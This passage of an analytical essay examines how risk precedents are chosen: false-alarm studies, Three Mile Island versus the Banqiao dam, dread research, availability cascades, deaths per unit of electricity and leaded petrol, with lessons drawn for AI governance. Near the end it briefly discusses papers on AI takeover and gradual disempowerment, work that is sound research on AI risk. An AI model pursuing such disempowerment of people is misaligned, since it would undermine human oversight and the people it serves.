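The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) could easily give readers the opposite impression. It was the agency's second volume under that title. For the first, published in 2001, contributors studied health and environmental hazards between 1896 and 2000, including asbestos and mad cow disease, and asked whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm. In every case, there had been an early warning but nobody had taken preventive action. The agency drew twelve lessons from these cases.

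The 2001 volume is a good source on how officials come to ignore a sound warning. It is no better than Pessimists Archive as a guide to how often warnings are sound, because it excluded warnings that proved wrong. The second volume, which added leaded petrol among other cases, is slightly more varied. PreventionWeb, a disaster-prevention website, counts five stories in it that show the benefits of responding quickly, but the warnings in those five were also right.

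The editors of the first volume knew it lacked cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary. They invited industry representatives to submit some, but received no suitable examples. For the second volume, two researchers searched for such cases.

### Checking 88 alleged false alarms

For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had described as overreactions to environmental or health risks. Most came from just four works on exaggerated scares.

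They counted a case as a real *regulatory false positive* only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national reviews, then individual studies. Their full list breaks down as follows.

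| Hansen and Tickner's category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Hair dyes and certain cancers |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

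Besides saccharin, the false positives were the 1976 swine flu programme, the slow approval of food irradiation in the United States, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Only saccharin and irradiation involve fear of a technology or product. Hansen and Tickner also defend some of these decisions. For example, saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and regulators could not have known when they required a warning label in 1977 that the mechanism did not apply to humans.

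The result is damaging to the four works that supplied most of the cases. These works looked for overreactions, so false alarms should have been common among their cases. Hansen and Tickner instead counted seven real risks for every regulatory false positive.

But the result depends heavily on the definitions. A case counts as a false positive only if there is high confidence that there was no harm, whereas a real risk requires only a hazard and some exposure to it. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, although the critics' complaint was that people had exaggerated its effects. An expensive rule against a small but real risk can therefore never count as a false positive, even though Hansen and Tickner begin by listing "over-regulation of minor risks" among critics' fears.

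Counting only alarms that led to regulation also excludes cases that matter for the argument about AI. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm by any ordinary standard, and it lowered vaccination rates in Britain, but it is excluded because no government restricted the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms were groundless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 15. That is probably too many, since the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. If the 32 undecided cases also proved groundless, the total would be 47, more than half the list.

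Some of the judgements are also open to dispute. Hansen and Tickner class the food additive monosodium glutamate as a real risk, while American regulators consider it generally safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they published their criteria and the whole list so that others could do their own classification. A fairer test would have people from both sides classify the cases separately and report how often they agreed.

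Even perfect agreement would not support Hansen and Tickner's broader conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. The list includes only cases that somebody had complained about, so it leaves out needless rules that nobody wrote about, and Hansen and Tickner did not count missed hazards in the same way. To find out how often precautionary rules are needless, researchers would have to check a random sample from a full register of them.

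## Three Mile Island, the Banqiao dam and why some disasters are remembered

The collapse of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975 killed tens of thousands of people or more, making it one of the deadliest technological disasters. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, killed no one immediately. Yet people rarely cite Banqiao in arguments about technology, while Three Mile Island became a standard reference and changed the nuclear industry.

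### A reactor and a dam

At about 4 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened, then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it had closed. Other instruments suggested that the system had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply while the cooling water was escaping. About half the core melted.

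The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. The roughly two million people living nearby received an average extra dose about one-sixth that of a chest X-ray. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that the main effect on health was mental stress. Some later researchers have argued that cancer rates rose downwind, but most studies have found no convincing link to the accident.

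After the Three Mile Island accident, regulators tightened the rules on operator training and control rooms, and the US licensed no further reactor construction until 2012. But the decline often blamed on the accident had already begun. Utilities had cancelled about 40 planned reactors before it because demand for electricity was slowing and construction costs were rising.

In August 1975 Typhoon Nina stalled over the Chinese province of Henan and dropped more than a metre of rain in a day on the worst-hit area. The Banqiao dam gave way in the early hours of 8 August, and 61 other dams in the province failed. About ten million people lived in the flooded area. Chen Xing, a hydrologist involved in the design, had recommended 12 sluice gates to release floodwater, but the dam had only five. His warning would make as good a moral tale as Roger Boisjoly's before the *Challenger* launch, but nobody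 can be sure that 12 gates would have coped with such a storm.

The government kept the details secret for decades, and estimates of the deaths still differ by a factor of nine.

| Estimated deaths | What the figure covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | The flood itself | Official Chinese figures |
| 171,000 | The flood, plus 145,000 deaths from famine and disease | Figures attributed to Henan's hydrology department |
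| 230,000 | All causes | Eight members of a national advisory body, repeated by Human Rights Watch in 1995 |
| 240,000 | All causes | A television documentary of 2005 |

Much of the gap between estimates of the Banqiao death toll depends on whether they include people who died in the following weeks, cut off by water and short of food. The sources also had interests that could have influenced their estimates. The state that published the lowest figure had built the dams, and the advisers who gave 230,000 were campaigning against another dam, the Three Gorges.

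### Two airships from the same base

The reactor and the dam differ in too many ways to show why only one became famous. Two airship accidents are easier to compare. Soon after midnight on 4 April 1933, the USS *Akron*, a helium-filled US Navy airship based at Lakehurst, New Jersey, fell into the Atlantic in a storm, killing 73 of the 76 men aboard. Four years later the *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, killing 35 of the 97 people aboard and one person on the ground.

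The *Akron* sank at sea at night, with nobody there to photograph it. Newsreel crews were waiting for the *Hindenburg* because it was making its first North Atlantic crossing of the season, and a radio reporter, Herbert Morrison, was recording a commentary that is still used in documentaries. The comparison is imperfect, since the *Hindenburg* carried paying passengers and the swastika, and fire may frighten people more than drowning does. But the death toll cannot explain why the *Hindenburg* became the more famous disaster.

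*Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster* (Landymore) quotes Michael Wooldridge as saying that the *Hindenburg* fire "destroyed global interest in airships". Like the usual story of Three Mile Island, this overstates the effect of one event. Britain had already abandoned its passenger airships after the R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people, and the US Navy had lost both the *Akron* and its sister ship. By 1939 flying boats were carrying passengers across the Atlantic. A ban on hydrogen might have saved some lives, but airships would still have been slower than aeroplanes.

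### What a famous disaster has

Good pictures help people remember a disaster, even if the pictures show nothing going wrong. Photographs of Three Mile Island usually show its cooling towers, which had no part in the accident. The accident also drew reporters to the station's gates and kept people in suspense for several days about whether a bubble of hydrogen would explode. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident.

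To be remembered, a disaster must happen where journalists are free to report it, or its effects must reach a country where they are. The Soviet authorities said nothing at first about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986, but a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. The Banqiao flood in Henan left no such evidence abroad. A disaster is also easier to remember if it has a date and a cause that fit into a sentence, which slow harms such as lead poisoning from petrol lack.

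People also have to keep talking about a disaster for it to be remembered. Opponents of nuclear power had good reason to mention Three Mile Island, and opponents of the Three Gorges Dam did much to publicize Banqiao abroad. Defenders of nuclear power now cite Banqiao to show how dangerous the alternatives can be.

Four chosen disasters cannot show how much each of these features matters. Better evidence comes from *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), a study of about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 by the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg. It estimates that a food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage on American television news. It also finds that the US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with the Olympic Games. The Games do not change how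 many people need help, so this is good evidence that attention itself affects what governments do.

### Dread in Slovic's rating studies

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the *availability heuristic* in 1973. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, participants judged that tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many.

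Ease of recall does not fully explain the fear of nuclear power, though, because the fear was strong before any famous accident. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Paul Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported a survey carried out before Three Mile Island. They asked 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a business club and 15 professional risk assessors to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. These are some of the ranks, with 1 as the riskiest.

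| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Business club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Other electric power | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year of all 30 hazards, but still ranked it as the riskiest, so a mistaken death count does not fully explain their ranking. When the researchers asked about an especially disastrous year, League members multiplied their estimate for nuclear power by about 100. The experts' risk ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the technical estimates of annual deaths, compared with 0.62 for the League members' ratings.

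To find out what else people had in mind, Slovic and colleagues asked them to rate hazards on characteristics such as how new they were and whether exposure was voluntary. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings rise and fall together. *Perception of Risk* (1987) reports that two factors explained most of the variation across 81 hazards and 18 characteristics. Hazards high in *dread* seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. Hazards high in *unknown risk* seem new, invisible and poorly understood, with delayed effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more a hazard inspired dread, the more strictly people wanted governments to regulate it.

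Slovic used these factors to explain why accidents have such different consequences. The public learns little from a train crash that kills many people, because they understand trains and know they sometimes crash. An accident in an unfamiliar system can be a *signal* that the people in charge do not understand it and that worse may follow. This fits Three Mile Island well. Nobody died, but the public learned that trained operators had misread their instruments for hours.

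The original samples were small and far from representative. Slovic's group also mostly analysed averages, which makes the factors seem to explain more than they do. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that the factors explain only about a fifth of the differences between individuals' ratings. They seem fairly durable, since Christine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber found much the same pattern when they repeated the 1978 version of the study decades later.

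### How an availability cascade works

Ratings like these describe individuals, but *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, tries to explain how a whole society comes to share a fear. It describes a self-reinforcing process that starts when someone raises an alarm. Most people who hear it have no information of their own, so they take other people's concern as evidence and repeat it. Repetition makes the danger easier to recall and therefore more believable. Doubters begin to keep quiet because they do not want to seem callous. Campaigners, whom Kuran and Sunstein call *availability entrepreneurs*, publicize the alarm, and politicians respond to the demand for action. Their response creates more news and looks like official confirmation of the danger.

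Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a buried chemical dump. Newspapers reported leaks, and a resident named Lois Gibbs organised her neighbours. In August 1978 the state declared an emergency and advised pregnant women and small children to leave, which frightened the families who stayed. The campaign helped produce a federal law on toxic waste sites in 1980. Kuran and Sunstein think the evidence of harm never justified the alarm, but other researchers dispute this.

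A simple model shows how sensible people can reach the wrong answer together. Suppose a technology is safe, and that each person's private impression of it is right 60% of the time. People speak in turn, having heard everyone before them. If the first two call it dangerous, the third should agree even if her own impression is that it is safe, because the odds in favour of danger are

(0.6/0.4)² × (0.4/0.6) = 1.5 to 1.

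Everyone after her is in the same position, so the whole town calls it dangerous on the evidence of two people. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out and the process restarts with the next two. Both people in a pair are wrong with probability 0.4² = 16% and right with probability 0.6² = 36%, so a false alarm eventually takes hold with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31%. If 101 people voted privately instead, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

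In the same model, people are falsely reassured just as often when the technology is dangerous. Kuran and Sunstein accept that a cascade can spread a correct warning, so a critic who calls a fear a cascade still needs separate evidence about the hazard to refute it. In China, official secrecy about Banqiao kept a cascade from starting, although the danger was real.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

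Electricity generation is a good test of how far people's fear of a technology differs from the harm it does, because researchers can divide the deaths from each source by the electricity it has produced. Hannah Ritchie of the research website Our World in Data has compiled the most widely used figures, which count deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour. A terawatt-hour is about as much electricity as 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

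| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

On these figures, coal is about 800 times as deadly as nuclear power, even though the nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima accident. Nearly all of the hydropower figure comes from Banqiao, for which Ritchie uses the estimate of 171,000 deaths. Without Banqiao, the hydropower rate would be about 0.04. With the official toll of 26,000 it would be about 0.2, and with 240,000 about 1.8. Attributing all these deaths to hydropower is also debatable, since Banqiao's main purpose was to control floods.

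The nuclear figure depends on a similar choice, since it counts only a few hundred deaths from Chernobyl, while cancer researchers have projected about 16,000 across Europe by 2065. Using that projection would raise nuclear power's rate to about 0.2, still less than a hundredth of coal's. The coal figure is based on European data and is probably too low for countries with dirtier power stations and more people living near them.

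The table leaves out the damage from climate change, which comes mostly from coal, oil and gas. It also omits non-fatal illness, the hundreds of thousands of people who had to leave their homes around Chernobyl and Fukushima, and any link between civil reactors and nuclear weapons. Including these harms would not make coal look safe. When Germany closed reactors after Fukushima, coal replaced much of their output, and Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

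### Nuclear precedents in arguments about AI

Writing on AI governance often draws on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that take lessons from it. They cover the first attempts to control atomic energy, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and safety rules for nuclear power stations. Hatz searched for nuclear terms, so the count is not evidence that scholars prefer nuclear precedents to others. But Hatz also cites broader reviews of AI governance proposals, in which nuclear models seem to dominate wherever the subject is catastrophe or international security. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, borrows from product safety law.

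Hatz argues that many of these works do not depend on software being like uranium, although critics often object that the two are nothing alike. Some works borrow concepts. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Others use the 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy to show that governments can take radical proposals seriously. Selection does little harm to either use, because a concept can be useful however its author came across it, and one radical plan is enough to show that governments can take such proposals seriously.

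Hatz also values nuclear history for its warnings about what fails, and selection matters more for this use. Boudreaux and colleagues infer from the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, that rivals will not accept an agreement that locks in one country's lead. That is plausible, but a single rejection in the first months of the Cold War cannot show whether the plan failed because of its terms or because of the mistrust around it. Hatz notes that Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the same episode, caution that it is only one case and that the record may be biased.

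In public debate, speakers mostly turn to the accidents. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports a former safety lead's call for "layers of redundancy" before companies release their most advanced models. In *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl" and that it might make people pay attention. He was imagining an AI-powered attack on the energy system that causes a huge power failure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the head of an AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case because it would get governments to regulate. Russell has not named him, so nobody can check the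 remark.

Hinton and the unnamed executive Russell cites predict how people will react to a disaster, but neither considers Banqiao. The dam's collapse killed at least 800 times as many people as the roughly 30 who died in the Chernobyl explosion or from radiation sickness soon after, yet it did not become an international turning point. An AI disaster might become one only if people could see it and agree that AI had caused it.

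A power failure may not meet that condition. On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Overgrown trees had touched power lines in Ohio, and a software fault had silenced the alarms in a control room, so the operators did not realise how serious the problem was. The blackout led Congress to make reliability standards for the grid mandatory two years later, but those standards regulated power companies, and hardly anyone remembers the blackout as a software disaster.

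### When a vivid case is a good choice

People's dread of a technology may reflect a risk that doesn't show up in its death count. Suppose one technology kills 500 people every year, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million. The second kills 1,000 people a year on average, twice as many as the first. But over 50 years the first will kill 25,000 people, and there is a 99.5% chance that the second will kill nobody. Anyone who ranks the two by deaths over that period will almost certainly get the order wrong. League members who expected nuclear power to cause few deaths in an ordinary year and a great many in a disastrous one were reasoning about this kind of risk, as are AI researchers who fear losing control of their systems.

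This is a reason to pay attention to dread, but not to rely on it to measure risk. The Banqiao failure was the kind of rare catastrophe that dread should alert people to, yet most people find dams reassuring. Someone who says that AI has a small chance of causing a catastrophe still has to explain how it would happen and roughly how likely it is.

Famous disasters also tend to have the best records. Kemeny's commission could question operators under oath, whereas historians' estimates of the death toll at Banqiao still differ by more than 200,000. Later accounts of famous disasters can still be wrong. Landymore writes that the *Hindenburg* held "hundreds of thousands of pounds of hydrogen", but its 200,000 cubic metres of gas weighed about 40,000 pounds.

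A good investigation can also reveal cases that the public would otherwise not have heard of. Kemeny's commission found that the same type of relief valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at only 9% power. After about 20 minutes they worked out what was wrong and closed a backup valve. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned in a memo that the same mistake at a higher power could uncover the core. Nobody passed the warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

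## Leaded petrol and harms too slow to become a famous case

Few people outside China have heard of the Banqiao dam collapse, but it happened at a known time and place. Leaded petrol damaged people's health along almost every road in the world for most of the twentieth century, so gradually that nobody could say who had been hurt. The public became alarmed early on, in 1924, when the additive killed workers who made it.

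### From Dayton to the last pump in Algeria

On 9 December 1921, Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engine knock, the uneven burning of fuel that limits an engine's power. The treatment cost about a penny a gallon. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) lists scientists at Harvard, Yale and elsewhere who warned the company about tetraethyl lead. When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger, Midgley replied that the company had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. Sales began in February 1923.

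In the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. The story made front pages around the world, and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters to try to show that it was safe. He had taken a long holiday in Florida a year earlier to recover from lead poisoning, according to *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985).

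The Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard spoke for the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the lead additive, and called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, and Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on industrial lead poisoning, wanted it kept out of petrol. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban and urged the government to keep studying the public's exposure, but the government never did. Sales resumed, and from about 1930 roughly 90% of American petrol contained lead.

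The industry paid for the research. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, also ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. He argued that lead in the body was natural, that the body got rid of it, and that it did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults. For about 40 years, hardly anyone independent of the industry checked these claims.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, came across the problem while measuring lead in meteorites to date the Earth. Lead from clothes, air and water kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he reported that the northern hemisphere's atmosphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe reviewed the article before publication and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but wanted it published so that others could demolish it. Ice cores and ocean sediments later supported Patterson.

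The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a health-based limit on lead in petrol in February 1972, when few published studies supported one, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. Car makers also needed unleaded petrol, because lead ruins catalytic converters. The phase-out had begun before the most famous study of children appeared in 1979. In that study, Herbert Needleman and colleagues collected baby teeth from more than 2,000 pupils in two towns near Boston and compared 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth contained little. None had symptoms of lead poisoning, but the high-lead group scored about 4.5 points lower on IQ tests. Two psychologists later accused Needleman of misconduct, and a university hearing board cleared him.

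The EPA cut the permitted amount of lead in petrol by about 90% from 1986, and a complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars in July 2021, according to the UN Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

### Counting the damage

Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the decline of lead in petrol. This was strong evidence that much of this lead had come from cars. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben (2022) used the same connection, along with national blood tests and records of petrol use, to estimate children's blood lead in the decades before national testing began. They concluded that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 points per person and 5.9 for people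 born in the late 1960s.

The total IQ loss is less certain than it looks. Nobody took representative blood samples from children in the 1950s and 1960s, so the researchers estimated their lead levels with a statistical model. They then converted those levels into lost IQ using a curve from other studies, which had to separate the effect of lead from that of poverty. Some of the lead came from paint and pipes rather than petrol.

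Estimates of deaths vary much more. Type Investigations (2000) cites a 1985 EPA estimate that up to 5,000 Americans a year died from lead-related heart disease before the phase-out. Bruce Lanphear and colleagues (2018) followed more than 14,000 American adults and attributed about 256,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease to lead. UNEP's global figure matches one that Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield published in 2011. The Global Burden of Disease project and two World Bank economists, Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana, have estimated the deaths that lead from all sources still causes.

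| Estimate | Deaths a year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, 1985 | up to 5,000 | Heart disease in the US before the phase-out |
| Lanphear and colleagues, 2018 | 256,000 | Heart and circulatory disease in the US, lead from all sources |
| Tsai and Hatfield, 2011 | 1.2 million | Deaths worldwide that removing lead from petrol prevents |
| Global Burden of Disease, for 2019 | 0.9 million | Deaths worldwide, lead from all sources |
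| Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, for 2019 | 5.5 million | Heart and circulatory disease worldwide, lead from all sources |

The last two estimates cover the same year but differ by a factor of six, mainly because they link lead to death in different ways. The Global Burden of Disease researchers counted deaths from the rise in blood pressure that lead causes. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana used studies that directly compare death rates between people with more and less lead in their blood. This method includes lead's other damage to the heart and arteries, but also any effect of smoking or poverty that the studies failed to remove. Their range is 2.3 to 8.3 million deaths. Both teams also had to estimate blood lead levels in many poor countries, where few people have been tested.

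None of these figures is a death toll for leaded petrol. The 1.2 million comes from comparing the actual world with one that never removed lead from petrol, and most of the lead people now take in comes from other sources, such as batteries, paint and cookware.

### Why it is hard to use as a precedent

A speaker who cites the *Hindenburg* has to describe only one evening in 1937. A history of leaded petrol could start in 1921, 1923 or 1926, and accounts also differ on when it ended, with many dating the American ban to 1986.

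Leaded petrol also lacks identifiable victims. Suppose a population has an average IQ of 100, with a standard deviation of 15, and everyone loses five points. The share scoring below 70 would rise from 2.3% to 4.8%. Among 100 million people, that is another 2.5 million, but no doctor could say which of the people below 70 would have scored above it without lead. *Cognitive Pollution Revisited* (2026), an essay on diffuse harm, makes the same point about the cause: "no single tank of fuel caused a measurable injury".

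Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give three reasons why people overlook such harms. The harms have no striking moment, they are hard to attribute to one cause, and measuring them requires long studies with a well-chosen baseline. All three reasons applied to lead, and people also didn't dread it as they do nuclear power.

The selection formula from the start of this history of errors applies here too. If sudden and slow disasters were equally common, and people remembered 80% of the sudden ones but 5% of the slow ones, only one in 17 of the disasters they remembered would be slow.

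People later forgot the 1920s dispute. Kovarik reports that none of the lawyers in the 1974 lawsuits over leaded petrol knew about it. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the *New York Times* called the ordinance the first of its kind, although the paper had covered the bans of the 1920s.

People remembered the New Jersey deaths, but the accident may have directed attention to the wrong problem. Companies blamed careless workers and promised stricter discipline. Hamilton replied that a company might control conditions in a factory, "but how are you going to control the whole country?"

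### Who produced the evidence

Accidents such as *Challenger* are useful for studying safeguards because investigators can ask which barrier failed and when, but leaded petrol is more useful for studying who produces the evidence regulators depend on.

Rosner and Markowitz trace this through the contracts for the first major safety study. General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust on animals. In September 1923 the Bureau was largely free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 it had to submit manuscripts to the company for "comment and criticism", and two months later Ethyl got the right to approve them. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in their letters in case the press saw them. The Bureau's report, which found little danger to the public, came out the day after the fifth worker died. Emery Hayhurst, a respected health official in Ohio, then defended leaded petrol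 in an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* while he was a paid consultant to Ethyl.

Kehoe's research had another problem, which would have misled even an honest investigator. By the time he measured "normal" levels of lead, almost everyone had absorbed some from industry, so he had no unexposed group for comparison. This is close to selecting on the dependent variable. Patterson found the missing comparison in ice that formed before the industry existed.

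A slow harm from AI could be hard to detect for the same reason. If nearly everyone comes to rely on AI assistants, researchers will struggle to find similar people who do not. Measuring memory, attention, judgement or loneliness now would preserve a baseline that nobody can reconstruct later, because these leave no physical record like the lead in ice cores.

### Slow cases in writing about AI

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, uses tobacco and oil companies in this way. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The American Petroleum Institute commissioned a 1968 report that linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas, but in 1980 it published a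 booklet that played down the danger. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from these cases that AI developers should disclose what they know about risks and that outsiders should verify it. They say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies.

Both cases are in the report because companies hid evidence and the public later found out, but one such case is enough to support the recommendation. If a company can mislead regulators for decades, independent checks are worth having even if most companies are honest. The report's evidence about oil is partly hindsight. It credits ExxonMobil's researchers with modelling future warming with 63–83% accuracy, but nobody could have known that when they made the projections. The report also mentions that the projections agreed with those of independent academics at the time, which is a fairer sign of what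 the company knew.

Tobacco is a slow harm that did become famous, probably in part because of lawsuits. They forced companies to release internal documents, and the 1998 settlement, worth at least $200 billion over 25 years, gave people a specific date and sum to cite.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden takeover by AI with a gradual accumulation of smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses, that weakens society until an ordinary shock causes it to collapse. The paper compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. The comparison illustrates the argument but does not show that AI's harms will add up in the same way.

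*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states came to educate their citizens and give them political rights partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work, the paper argues, states and companies will have less reason to serve people. The paper uses history to describe a mechanism that protected people, not to cite a past case of disempowerment. Its argument therefore depends on how much of that protection came from people being needed and how much from laws, elections and protest.

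*The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) uses lead as a model for harm from AI. Šucha suggests that AI systems that regulators class as low-risk could together weaken attention and judgement, after long delays and with worse effects on the young. He calls the claims about whole populations speculative and says what would count against them, such as long-term studies that find no change in attention beyond differences people already had. This restraint is sensible because AI has no equivalent of the blood test that measures a dose of lead. Li and colleagues, who compare AI with social media, likewise say that repeated use can help people and that the comparison only suggests what to measure.

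Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The history of leaded petrol partly supports him. Cities banned it within weeks of the 1924 deaths, and a coalition of scientists and regulators eventually got rid of it. But the first wave of opposition collapsed after one reassuring report, and the second came about 40 years later. People may well resist a gradual harm from AI but do so too late.

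### What the evidence of 1925 could support

Henderson warned in 1925 that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Rosner and Markowitz place the warning at the May conference, while *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* dates it to a speech a month earlier. The warning now seems prophetic, but Henderson had also told reporters in 1924 that a car with a fault on Fifth Avenue could cause "gas poisoning and mania" among people nearby. No such outbreak followed, and writers seldom quote that prediction. Quoting only the warning that came true makes the danger look more obvious than it was.

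Much of the case against leaded petrol was already strong. Doctors had known for centuries that lead builds up in the body, and Hamilton had found more than 500 cases of poisoning in Illinois industries. But the people poisoned in Illinois had absorbed far more lead than a pedestrian would, and the New Jersey workers had handled the concentrated additive. Nobody had shown that exhaust harmed the public. Laboratories could not readily measure small amounts of lead until the late 1960s, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, and nobody at the conference could have demonstrated a loss of a few IQ points.

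The evidence of safety was weak too. The committee's researchers examined 252 men, of whom 134 drove cars on leaded petrol or worked in garages that used it. They found some damaged red blood cells but no obvious poisoning. Even if none of the 134 was ill, the same method that bounds the yearly risk of nuclear war gives

1 − 0.05^(1/134) ≈ 2.2%

as the highest rate of illness that the result leaves reasonably open. In a country of about 115 million people, that would be 2.5 million cases. These men breathed more exhaust than most people did, but for only about two years, and the study included no children.

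The committee understood much of this. It warned that longer use might produce chronic disease "of a less obvious character" and that its investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". Refusing a permanent ban in January 1926 was therefore defensible on the evidence, as long as someone independent continued the investigation. Leaving that work to Ethyl would have been wrong even if lead had proved harmless.

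Evidence available at the time also contradicted the companies' claim that they had no alternative. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available, but he had described alcohol and benzene as known ways to reduce knock in his own 1922 paper. Historians disagree about how practical these were. Ford told a member of the committee that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to produce. At that price, the alcohol in a 10% blend would cost one or two cents per gallon of fuel, close to the cost of the lead. Ford was General Motors' main competitor, so its figures needed checking, but the conference's organisers dropped a planned session on rival additives and ended the conference after one day.

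## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the crash programmes that failed

People who want governments to speed up AI tend to cite successes, especially the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, and the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Both were crash programmes, in which a government puts large amounts of money and talent into one goal and accepts waste to reach it sooner.

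### Calls for a new Manhattan Project or Apollo

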